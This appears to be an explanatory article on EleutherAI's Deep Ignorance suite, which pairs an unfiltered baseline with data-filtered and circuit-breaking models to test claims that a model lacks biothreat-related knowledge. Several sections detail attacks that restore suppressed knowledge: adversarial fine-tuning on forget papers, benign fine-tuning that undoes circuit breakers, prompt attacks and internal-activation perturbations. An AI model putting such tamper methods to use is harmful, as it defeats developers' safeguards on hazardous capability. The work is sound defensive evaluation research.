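# Publishing Baseline and Safety-Treated Models Together to Test Claims of Missing Knowledge

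## What a claim of missing knowledge asserts, and why it needs a control

A knowledge-absence claim says that an AI model never learned, or no longer holds, a body of knowledge. This is a stronger claim than the more familiar one that a model will refuse to state what it knows. Developers of large language models have a practical reason to make it about subjects such as the engineering of dangerous viruses, because a clever prompt or a little further training can overcome a refusal but can't recover facts the model doesn't hold. Outsiders find the claim hard to check because a wrong answer looks much the same whatever caused it. One remedy is for the developer to publish two models, one made with the safety measure and one without, so that anyone can measure the difference. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a model trained on unfiltered text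 and 17 others with safety measures. The work came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. A developer who releases open weights lets anyone download those numbers, and cannot later recall the copies or stop people from altering them. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or at the end of training. Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word or word-piece (a token) across hundreds of billions of tokens. Annealing, also called midtraining, is a short last stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse requests, and attackers use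 it to undo that training. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to give a model the capability its developer tried to keep out. Data filtering is the removal of documents on a chosen subject before the model trains on them.

The model trained without the safety measure is the baseline, and the one trained with it is the treated model. If the safety measure is the only difference between them, they form a matched pair.

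### Three states behind one low score

A model that fails a test of dangerous biology may never have learned the subject, which is what developers who filter training data hope to achieve.

A model that fails to answer may also hold the facts and suppress them. Refusal training does this openly, and many methods of machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model until it stops giving certain answers, seem to do it less openly. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from the first group. For the unlearning methods of the time, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had shown before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the recovered facts, so the weights must still have held them after unlearning.

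The model may also be too weak to answer anything hard. A small or briefly trained model scores near chance on virology, but also on tax law and organic chemistry. It does lack the knowledge, but not because of the safety measure, and a larger model from the same developer with the same measure might have a good deal of it.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models in which he knew beforehand whether facts were missing or suppressed, and showed how poorly answers alone distinguish the two. He invented people, gave each a birth city, and taught these facts to two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. For comparison, he trained versions that never saw 48 of the people. He then made suppressed versions by unlearning those 48 while freezing the lower layers, so that the facts stayed encoded there by construction. He compared the two kinds using AUROC, here the chance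 that a randomly drawn fact scores higher in one model than in the other, where 0.5 means that the scores do not separate the models. AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58 for the models' answers, including answers to reworded questions, and 0.65 to 1.00 for measures of the network's internals or of how fast a model relearned.

One signal in the outputs did distinguish the suppressed models from the one that was never taught the facts. If a model's training included nothing about a person, it should have no tendency to rank that person's true birthplace below other cities. The never-taught GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0 (natural log), while the suppressed versions averaged −46 and −28, so suppression had made the correct answer far less likely than missing knowledge would. This signal is easy to obtain, but interpreting it requires a matched model that never learned the facts.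 The experiment is also small, run by a single author on one-word facts in models far below current size, so it supports the principle better than it supports any particular threshold.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer filters virology out of its training data and reports that the finished model scores 27% on a four-option virology test, where blind guessing gives 25%. The model may lack knowledge of virology, it may have that knowledge but suppress it, or it may be weak at every subject. The test may also be at fault, because even a model with expert knowledge could score 27% if the answer key were garbled or the model could not follow the format.

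Now the developer publishes the baseline, which has the same design and settings and was trained on the same amount of text, but without the filter. Outsiders run both models on the virology test and a test of general knowledge. The table uses invented figures to show the pattern each explanation predicts.

| Why the treated model scores 27% on virology | Baseline on virology | General test, baseline and treated |
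|---|---|---|
| It never learned virology | 55% | 45% and 45% |
| It holds virology and suppresses it | 55% | 45% and 45% |
| Every model from this recipe is too weak | 27% | 27% and 27% |
| The safety measure damaged the model as a whole | 55% | 45% and 29% |
| The virology test is faulty | 27% | 45% and 45% |

A baseline score of 55% rules out a faulty test and a weak recipe, since a sister model did well on the same questions. Equal scores on general knowledge rule out overall damage. The baseline's score cannot distinguish ignorance from suppression, because the top two rows of the table are identical. Outsiders can distinguish them if they know how the developer made the treated model, since filtering includes no step that teaches a model to withhold knowledge. Otherwise, they need to fine-tune both models and see how quickly the treated one catches up.

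A test can also be unfair to only one of the models. A virology filter might remove many quizzes, and the treated model would then score badly because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning their baseline and a filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after using their keyword filter to remove biology. Both models gained about two percentage points on the biology test, and the filtered model still scored well below the baseline. They concluded that missing knowledge was the most likely cause of its lower score.

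### What the comparison estimates

A baseline model serves the same purpose as the control group in a clinical trial. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the major purpose of a control group is to separate the effects of the treatment from those of other causes, such as the natural course of the disease or the patients' expectations. The control patients show what would have happened without the treatment, but only if the two groups are alike in everything else that could influence the outcome. The FDA adds that a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an established one must have been able to tell an effective drug from an ineffective one. Similarly, a baseline model that scores well above chance on a knowledge test proves that the test can detect knowledge.

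EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language post on the paper of that name, bases its causal claims on the same reasoning, since the models share their size and training settings and differ only in their data. The analogy with a trial is weaker in one respect, because a matched pair has only one model on each side. When a trial randomly assigns many patients to each arm, chance differences tend to cancel out, but a single pair can still be affected by run-to-run variation, meaning chance differences between models trained by the same recipe.

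What a pair yields is an estimate of the effect of the measure. If B is the baseline's score, T the treated model's score and c the score from guessing, the effect in points is B − T, and the removed share is

(B − T) / (B − c).

In the invented example, the effect is 55 − 27 = 28 points, and the removed share is 28/30, or 93%. Neither number measures how safe the treated model is. A second developer with a much stronger recipe might have a baseline that scores 90% and a treated model that scores 60%. The effect would be slightly larger, at 30 points, but this treated model would answer more virology questions correctly than the first developer's untreated one. Someone worried about misuse would look at the 60% score and want to know what a model at that level enables people to do, which the difference between the scores doesn't show.

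### WMDP-Bio, a test by proxy

Most of the Deep Ignorance results come from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

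Li and colleagues built a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. A public exam on how to build a biological weapon would spread that information, so they collected questions on material that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of it. One question asks which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which is a routine question in gene therapy.

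Li and colleagues could test whether the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge because, while assembling the benchmark, they had set aside 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models before and after applying their own unlearning method, and each model's accuracy was similar on the private and public questions. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more hazardous ones of the same form. However, the test covered only two models and one unlearning method, and the private questions were still exam questions.

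According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to assist misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They add that an unlearned model with a low score may retain hazardous knowledge but decline to answer. To check for this, they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal states of their unlearned models. The probes were only slightly more accurate than chance, which they took as a sign that the knowledge was more than superficially hidden. Kaleem's later experiments make that inference look less secure, because some unlearned models fell to the level of a never-taught model on linear probes but still relearned the facts much faster.

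O'Brien and colleagues state that WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge related to biological risk, not the ability to cause harm, which may also require interpreting images or using software tools. A model's score when answering from memory also does not show what it can do with a relevant scientific paper in its prompt. In a separate test, they found that filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

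### The two corrected versions

WMDP-Bio has a more mundane defect. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer, with no knowledge of biology, scores 46%. For a claim of missing knowledge, this causes error in an unusual direction, since a model that knows no biology but is good at multiple-choice tests would appear to know a fair amount.

Their first correction removes questions that models can answer from the options alone. They showed three other language models the four options without the question, and the models picked the right answer between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, and dropping those left the 868-question multiple-choice subset. The scores below are for their baseline and two filtered models. The strong filter removes more of the annealing data than the weak one.

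| Questions | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

On the full set, the weakly filtered model appears to have kept a good part of the subject. On the corrected set its score falls to 33.9%, which raises the removed share from 42% to about 51%. Even 51% may understate the filter's effect, because the correction is incomplete. A question stays in the corrected set if at least one of the three models failed to guess it. Based on the published figures, those models score roughly 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining 868 questions, still without seeing them. A good guesser can therefore score in the low thirties, so 25% is too low a floor for this format.

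The second correction is a cloze test, which never shows the model the four answers side by side. This prevents it from comparing options, the source of most tricks. The tester presents the question, calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation, adjusts for length so that short answers gain no advantage, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with an option like "Both A and C", which left a cloze subset of 1,076 questions. The filtered models scored at chance on this subset. EleutherAI's summary that filtering can bring WMDP-Bio scores down to near-random chance fits the cloze results well but the multiple-choice results rather loosely.

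### Two older practices

Researchers on machine unlearning have long judged their methods by comparison with a second model, retrained without the data to be forgotten. The field grew up around deletion requests, such as those under European privacy law. Under its central definition, unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained from scratch without that data, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a chosen tolerance. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) describes a standard of this kind, used in the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), calls the retrained model the usual gold standard, and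 the experiments in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) still rely on one. Zhang and colleagues also note that anyone who can retrain the model has little need of an unlearning method.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that a lower score is not always better. A model that never saw the data will still get some answers partly right, while a model that refuses everything can score close to zero and behave nothing like it. They also object to calling a low WMDP score unlearning, because the benchmark names a subject rather than a definite set of documents, and they class what it measures as capability suppression. Data filtering partly answers this objection, because the filter's rule does pick out a definite set. A filtered model is then close to the retrained reference that unlearning researchers want, and O'Brien and colleagues offer theirs as a test-bed for that purpose. Unlearning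 research uses the never-taught model as the yardstick for a model that once knew the facts, whereas a matched pair published to support a claim of missing knowledge tests the never-taught model against one that knows the facts.

The other practice comes from research on how training data shape a model. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on a public text collection called the Pile. They then trained all eight again on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, and published both sets with 154 checkpoints for each model. The paired models showed no clear benefit from deduplication, contrary to common advice, and anyone could download both sets to check. The two sets were not perfectly matched, which is a problem filtering tends to create. Deduplication shrank the Pile to 207 billion tokens, so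 the second set had to go through its data about one and a half times to reach the same 300 billion tokens of training. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that this repetition hurt benchmark scores. O'Brien and colleagues later built the Deep Ignorance models on the architecture of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, and they also had to repeat some text in the filtered versions to keep the amount of training equal.

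## What the Deep Ignorance suite contains and how its models were matched

The Deep Ignorance models all have the same network design, with 6.9 billion parameters. A full training run covers 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. O'Brien and colleagues used the same training settings for every run and changed only the text, except for six models that they also altered after training. They trained just long enough for the baseline to pass 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, then used the rest of their computing budget to train filtered versions. The models are therefore weaker than other open models of similar size. They also skipped the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, so the models tend to continue a text rather than hold a conversation.

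The pretraining text consisted of about 410 million documents from DCLM, a public collection of English web pages. Half of the annealing text was web pages not used in pretraining. The other half included 11.45 billion tokens of academic papers, 8.43 billion of instructions with model answers, 3.68 billion from Wikipedia and 1.41 billion from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. O'Brien and colleagues followed the annealing recipe of OLMo 2, an open model, except that they included more science because they wanted the baseline to do well on WMDP-Bio. This was a sensible choice, since a filter can only show an effect if the unfiltered model learned the subject, but it makes the gap between the models depend partly on how much science the baseline was trained on.

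### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues needed examples of the text they wanted to remove, and took them from the "forget" set that Li and colleagues had published with WMDP-Bio for use in unlearning. That set contains 24,453 biology papers, including the ones the benchmark's questions came from. A companion "retain" set contains 66,360 papers on general biology.

The researchers first built a blocklist. They ran 15,231 of the forget papers through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to extract scientific terms that would rarely appear in ordinary text. They then used the same model to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. Finally, they dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

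The filter searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. The strong filter deletes all the others, which make up 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents.

The weak filter sends those documents to a classifier instead. O'Brien and colleagues built the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them examples of unwanted material. Since the forget set consists almost entirely of scientific papers, they had another model rewrite many of the papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added roughly 75,000 web documents that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and gives each chunk a probability of being unwanted. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the filter deletes the document.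 This removed 4.96% of documents in the annealing data, about half as many as the strong filter removed. In an example from the paper, the blocklist flags a sentence telling people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, and the classifier lets it through.

Both settings err towards deleting too much. In tests on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but between 42% and 56% of what it flagged was harmless, depending on the test set. The harmless share may be higher in the real training data. An "extra weak" version of the filter, which deletes a document only if the classifier gives some part of it a probability above 0.5, removed 0.94% of pretraining documents. By that standard, only about one in nine of the documents the strong filter deletes is probably about the target subject. The blocklist includes ordinary biology terms such as "bioinformatics",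 "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells". A strongly filtered model has therefore lost a good deal of virology, immunology and laboratory science as well as the material the filter was meant to remove.

Building the filter and applying it to both training stages took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, only 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed for one full training run. Using the classifier only on the annealing data reduced this to 0.61%. These figures leave out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors at little cost. For a developer who wants to publish a matched pair, the main expense is the second training run. Each run in this suite took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues carried out all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

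### The 18 models

The Deep Ignorance suite has two untreated models and 16 with filtered data or other safety measures. The untreated models are the baseline, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, and a copy of it saved before annealing. The baseline's model card instead lists one baseline and 17 treated models, but the 17 include the untreated copy.

| Group | Models | What it helps to isolate |
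|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no safety measure | 2: before and after annealing | What annealing adds to the baseline |
| Filtered, saved before annealing | 3: strong, weak and extra weak | The effect of filtering pretraining alone |
| Filtered in both stages | 5: four combinations of strong and weak, and one extra weak throughout | How strict the filter must be, and at which stage |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 2: with and without latent adversarial training | Suppression in a model that learned the subject |
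| Filtered, then circuit breaking | 4: the same two methods on two filtered models | What suppression adds to filtering |
| Strongly filtered, with false biology documents | 2: subtle and obvious falsehoods | Whether false information adds to missing information |

The names of the downloadable models can be misleading. The model that O'Brien and colleagues call "Weak Filter" in their main results had the strong filter in pretraining and the weak one only in annealing. A different model had the weak filter in both stages. Below, "the weakly filtered model" means the one from the main results.

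Annealing is short but rich in science, so a few billion tokens of academic papers could restore knowledge that a filter had kept out during pretraining. Outsiders can check for this by comparing checkpoints saved before and after annealing. They can also compare models with different combinations of strong and weak filtering. For example, two of the models had the same strongly filtered pretraining and differ only in how their annealing data were filtered, so they match each other more closely than either matches the baseline.

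Circuit breaking suppresses knowledge in a finished model. The trainer adds small adjustable matrices at several layers and trains them to keep the network's internal activity the same on harmless text, but to point it in a direction unrelated to the original one on text about the unwanted subject. This scrambles the processing that would lead to an answer. In latent adversarial training, the trainer also disturbs the internal activity in ways designed to bring out the unwanted answers, and trains the model to withstand this. O'Brien and colleagues chose these methods because they were among the hardest to undo in earlier comparisons.

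The unfiltered models with circuit breaking are especially useful for testing claims that a model lacks knowledge. They started as the baseline, so they certainly learned the biology before the treatment. Outsiders can therefore take a test meant to distinguish suppression from ignorance and try it on both these models and the ones trained on filtered data.

The last two models read false biology during annealing. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, rewrite the forget papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a layperson would not notice, while the other replaced the content with heavy-handed references to high-school cell biology. They expected that false beliefs would make the true facts even harder to teach later. The false documents did seem to slow learning slightly under attack, but the researchers found no convincing benefit over filtering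 alone, and the filtered models' benchmark scores often rose. Text full of wrong facts should not teach right ones. They suspect that the models became more familiar with biological language and so got better at exploiting the test. (O'Brien and colleagues write that they mixed these documents into the annealing data, although EleutherAI lists them under post-training.)

### The files that came with them

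For most models, the release includes intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. EleutherAI provides 101 checkpoints for each model saved before annealing and 11 for each annealed model. The circuit-breaking models have only a final version because the developers made them from finished models. Outsiders can use the intermediate checkpoints to compare the baseline with a filtered model during training and find when their scores begin to diverge. They can also check whether a difference holds across neighbouring checkpoints or appears in just one.

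The checkpoints are in a format that common software can load. EleutherAI wrote in the model card that it was also uploading the original checkpoints from GPT-NeoX, its training library, along with the optimizer states. An optimizer state contains the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of its next step. Researchers need it to resume a run much as the developers would have continued it, because with the weights alone they have to restart the optimizer from scratch.

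O'Brien and colleagues also link to their filtering and evaluation code and to the pretraining and annealing text on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They withheld the documents their filters removed.

### What was equal and what was not

EleutherAI states that all the models had identical pretraining and annealing setups except for the data that the filters removed, and that this allows causal claims about filtering. The settings do match. The runs share the number of layers, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size (about 4.2 million tokens) and the number of steps (119,209 in pretraining and 11,921 in annealing). But the training text differs in other ways besides the removal of filtered data.

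The filtered models went through their data slightly more than once to reach the same number of tokens as the baseline. If the documents that the strong filter removed from pretraining were of average length, about 42 billion of the 500 billion tokens were repeats. The true figure is probably higher, because long documents are more likely than short ones to contain two blocked terms. Training the filtered models on fewer tokens instead would have mixed the effect of missing biology with the effect of less training. Repeating some text seems the smaller problem, particularly since Biderman and colleagues saw no harm from more repetition in the Pythia models.

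During annealing, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents the weak filter removed with others that contained blocked terms but had passed the classifier, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. The weakly filtered model was therefore trained on more of these documents than the baseline was. They more likely raised its biology score than lowered it, so the measured effect of filtering is probably a little too small.

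The paper describes no such replacement for the strong filter. That filter also removed general scientific text, so the gap between the strongly filtered model and the baseline includes the effect of losing that text. The two filtered models score within about two and a half points of each other on both corrected versions of WMDP-Bio, which suggests that this loss does not explain much of the gap.

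Chance variation between training runs is harder to account for. The suite has one model for each recipe, so it can't be used to measure this variation directly by comparing two models trained on the same text. The order of the text also could not be the same for every model, because removing a document changes which others appear together in a batch. Results were consistent across five filter combinations, which is some reassurance, though several of those models share their pretraining data.

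### Fine-tuning the models on the missing subject

A low score after filtering is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge if an hour of further training reverses it, so O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the forget papers. Each run went through the set twice, totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Every model went through four runs, two that adjusted all the weights and two that used LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training small matrices added to them.

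This test was demanding in one respect, because the attacker gave the model the forget set, which includes the papers the benchmark's questions came from. The attack was also larger than earlier published attempts to restore dual-use biology knowledge in models of at least one billion parameters. The longest attack in O'Brien and colleagues' table of earlier work had 3,000 steps. The table lists how long each attack ran, but some succeeded long before they ended.

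The filtered models resisted the attack better than the baseline treated with circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, on both the multiple-choice and the cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement at more than tenfold, since earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models did learn some of the subject from the attack, as one would expect from 305 million tokens of relevant text, but more slowly than models that had once held the knowledge.

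Fine-tuning the baseline on the same forget papers shows how well a model of this size can do when it combines earlier knowledge with the attacker's data. If a filtered model stays well below that level, the papers have not replaced what it missed in pretraining. Without the baseline, a modest score after fine-tuning might only mean that the attack was poor or the network was too small.

O'Brien and colleagues plot the average of the four runs, with a band for their spread. The average summarizes the method fairly, but it makes the defense look stronger than it would against an attacker, who would keep only the best run. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that experiments like theirs put only a lower limit on what an attack can achieve, since someone else may find a better one. They also tried to strengthen the attack by mixing ordinary Wikipedia text into the forget papers, but this did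 not help.

The version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds an experiment with a different source of attack data. O'Brien and colleagues selected the 80,000 annealing documents that their classifier rated most likely to be unwanted. They fine-tuned the baseline and the weakly filtered model on 150 million tokens of this removed text, and separately on 150 million tokens of forget papers. The forget papers, which the main experiment had used, raised WMDP-Bio scores more, especially on cloze questions. The researchers expect the difference to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed, rather than only the top-scoring part.

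O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is enough. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and they point out that anyone able to run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, and note that Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests. That sum is at best a rough guide to an attacker's costs, because it also paid for benchmark questions that an attacker would not need. But the forget papers are a fairly harmless proxy, and finding and judging dangerous material would take more expertise. Nobody has yet measured how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to what a model learns from it.

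### Fine-tuning them on something else

The attack that most clearly separated filtering from suppression used no targeted biology. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the forget papers. They call this benign fine-tuning, because a business might do much the same when adapting a model to its own documents, without intending to remove a safeguard.

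After training on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the knowledge it had hidden came back. The articles cannot have supplied that knowledge, because the filtered models trained on the same articles and did not measurably improve. The circuit-breaking models must have had it all along.

That inference depends on having both kinds of model. Without a filtered model, a tester couldn't tell how much of the circuit-breaking model's recovery came from the new text. A flat score from the filtered model alone might mean that the fine-tuning was too weak to change anything. The test is also easy for outsiders to run, since it requires neither hazardous documents nor the skill to choose them. If a model never learned a subject, as its developer claims, its score should stay flat under this kind of training. But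 a flat score doesn't prove ignorance, because some future method of suppression might also survive benign fine-tuning.

### Attacks through the prompt and the network's internals

O'Brien and colleagues also tried attacks that don't change the model's weights. One placed 16 example questions with answers before the real question. Another used an automated search to find text that makes correct answers more likely when placed at the start of a prompt. Circuit breaking resisted the example questions better than filtering did, but filtering did better on average against the text found by the search. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to the example questions.

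The filtered models compared least favourably with the alternatives when the researchers altered the network's internal activity directly. The researchers optimised small disturbances at five layers so that a model would answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same disturbances to new questions. The attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test, where the baseline with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training resisted it better than the filtered models did. The attack failed on cloze questions. If the disturbances had uncovered real biological knowledge, they should have helped with both formats. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that they improved the models' use of multiple-choice tricks, but didn't confirm this.

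### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use facts supplied in its prompt. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of forget papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory and trivial with the abstract at hand. Each model answered them closed-book, with the question alone, and open-book, with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

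The filtered models and the baseline both did well on the open-book test. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made its answers worse even when the abstract was supplied. Filtering alone can't limit the use of supplied information in this way, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with circuit breaking. But when they fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstract, none of the defences worked.

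How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on where the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a model can find a passage with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model may add little. This is persuasive for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so for tasks that require combining many papers, where a capable model may help most. The open-book test did not cover such tasks. O'Brien and colleagues also see a possible advantage for developers who keep their weights private. These developers could filter a model and then give trusted users access to a separate database on the filtered subject.

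### Facts and tendencies

The resistance to fine-tuning seems to be specific to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether another pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters each, would comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues had developed both models and filtered one model's training data for toxic and otherwise harmful text. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more successful compliance.

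| Attack | Baseline | Filtered for harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Without an attack, the filtered model looks clearly safer than the baseline. That difference disappears after about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on examples of harmful compliance, and worked examples in the prompt affect the filtered model more than the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model can relearn to comply with a request or write in a toxic style from a few examples because these behaviors need little precise information. They suggest that scientific facts are harder to restore once the documents containing them are removed, because the facts are specific and come from a small share of the training documents. The models are small and differ from the Deep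 Ignorance suite in several respects, but the results are still a reason to confine claims based on filtering to bodies of fact, not to how a model will behave.

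## The case for publishing both models

Developers publish a baseline beside a filtered model so that outsiders can check what the filter did. The claim that filtering kept knowledge out of a model is causal, and nobody can test it with the filtered model alone. EleutherAI argues that because its training runs used identical settings, anyone who downloads the models can draw causal conclusions about the removed text. In its model card, EleutherAI also invites outsiders to "stress test data filtering" and to look for conditions under which the models resist tampering less well than the published experiments suggest. It considers such attacks especially important because the field has no standard benchmark for tamper resistance.

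In 2025, the usual alternative to publishing both models was a general statement about filtering, which is much harder to check. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading developers who had mentioned filtering harmful text out of their training data, and report that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they judged the result. Outsiders can't tell from such statements whether the filtering changed the model's knowledge.

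Most outsiders also can't build the missing control themselves. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* counts Deep Ignorance among only a handful of papers from outside the leading companies to train language models from scratch. A developer who has already paid for the second training run can give many other groups a control at almost no extra cost.

The evidence may also matter for a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. One kind rests on inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm even if someone tried to make it do so. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence of inability. But a model may also resist an attack because the attack is weak, and the easiest way to rule that out is to run the same attack on a model that has the knowledge.

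### The removed share, worked out twice

The removed share is the fraction of the baseline's above-chance score that the treated model loses. The table applies the formula to the scores on EleutherAI's model card, with chance at 25%. Each filtered model in the table had the same filter in both training stages, so the "weak" row is a different model from the weakly filtered one in the paper's main results.

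| Filter | Cloze score | Removed share | Multiple-choice score | Removed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 36.34% | | 42.97% | |
| Extra weak | 29.37% | 61% | 38.02% | 28% |
| Weak | 25.74% | 93% | 35.25% | 43% |
| Strong | 24.44% | 105% | 35.37% | 42% |

On the cloze test, the baseline scored 11.34 points above chance. The strong filter lowered the score by 11.90 points, or 105% of that margin, which put the filtered model slightly below chance. On the multiple-choice test, the strong filter removed 7.60 of the baseline's 17.97 points above chance, or 42%. Someone who saw only the cloze result would conclude that the filter had worked completely, but the multiple-choice result suggests that it removed less than half of the model's knowledge of the subject.

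Both tests have a limited number of questions, so some of this could be luck in which questions they contain. If B and T are the two scores as fractions and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is about

√[(B(1 − B) + T(1 − T)) / n].

The standard error of the difference is 2.0 points for the 1,076 cloze questions and 2.3 points for the 868 multiple-choice questions. The 95% intervals are roughly 8 to 16 points for cloze and 3 to 12 for multiple choice. Neither includes zero, so the filter had an effect in both formats. Applying the same errors to the removed share gives ranges of about 82% to 128% for cloze and 22% to 63% for multiple choice. These ranges don't overlap, so a shortage of questions can't explain why the formats disagree.

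The formula treats the two models' answers as independent, although both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones easy. If so, the true error is smaller. An exact calculation requires the number of questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Anyone who has both models can count these, but nobody can work them out from two published averages. (Neither calculation includes run-to-run variation.)

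Having the models also helps when published scores disagree. The baseline's multiple-choice score is 42.97% on the model card, but O'Brien and colleagues report 43.20% in one table and 43.55% in another. These are 373, 375 and 378 correct answers out of 868. The strongly filtered model scores 35.37% on the card and 34.68% in the paper, and using the paper's pair of scores raises its removed share from 42% to 47%. The differences are small, but outsiders can rerun the test to check which scores are correct.

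### Why the two formats disagree

One explanation is that 25% is too low a floor for the multiple-choice test. The three models that saw only the answer options scored roughly 27% to 34% on these 868 items. The share removed by the strong filter would be 54% with a floor of 29%, and 85% with a floor of 34%. Neither figure is a proper correction, because those models were much larger than the Deep Ignorance ones and may have guessed better. Outsiders could measure the right floor by showing the baseline and the filtered model only the answer options.

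The checkpoints saved before annealing support this explanation. Annealing raised the baseline's multiple-choice score by 4.7 points but its cloze score by only 0.3. For the strongly filtered model, the multiple-choice score rose by 2.1 points and the cloze score fell by 1.2. The annealing text included billions of tokens of questions and instructions with answers, so part of the rise probably came from exposure to the format. However, the smaller changes are within sampling error, and the baseline's annealing data also contained more biology papers.

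Another explanation is that the cloze test misses some knowledge. To pass a cloze question, a model must assign the exact wording of the right answer a higher probability than any of three wrong ones. A model with partial knowledge might fail this test and still recognize the right answer in a list. O'Brien and colleagues also tested other open models, including Google's Gemma-3 4B. It scored 52.42% on the multiple-choice subset, more than nine points above their baseline, but its cloze score of 36.15% was almost the same as the baseline's 36.34%. Either Gemma is much better at using shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, or the cloze test misses much of its knowledge.

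Both explanations are probably partly right. The strong filter removed between two-fifths and all of the knowledge these tests could detect in the baseline. A chance score on the cloze test doesn't rule out partial knowledge. A developer who published only the filtered model could report results from whichever format looked better. If both models are available, outsiders can run either format or write a new one.

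### Stronger filters and lower scores

A single pair might differ because one training run went badly. Comparing several filter strengths makes this explanation less likely, because the cloze score keeps falling as the filter gets stronger, from 36.34% to 29.37%, 25.74% and 24.44%. If filter strength made no difference, four scores would land in this order only one time in 24.

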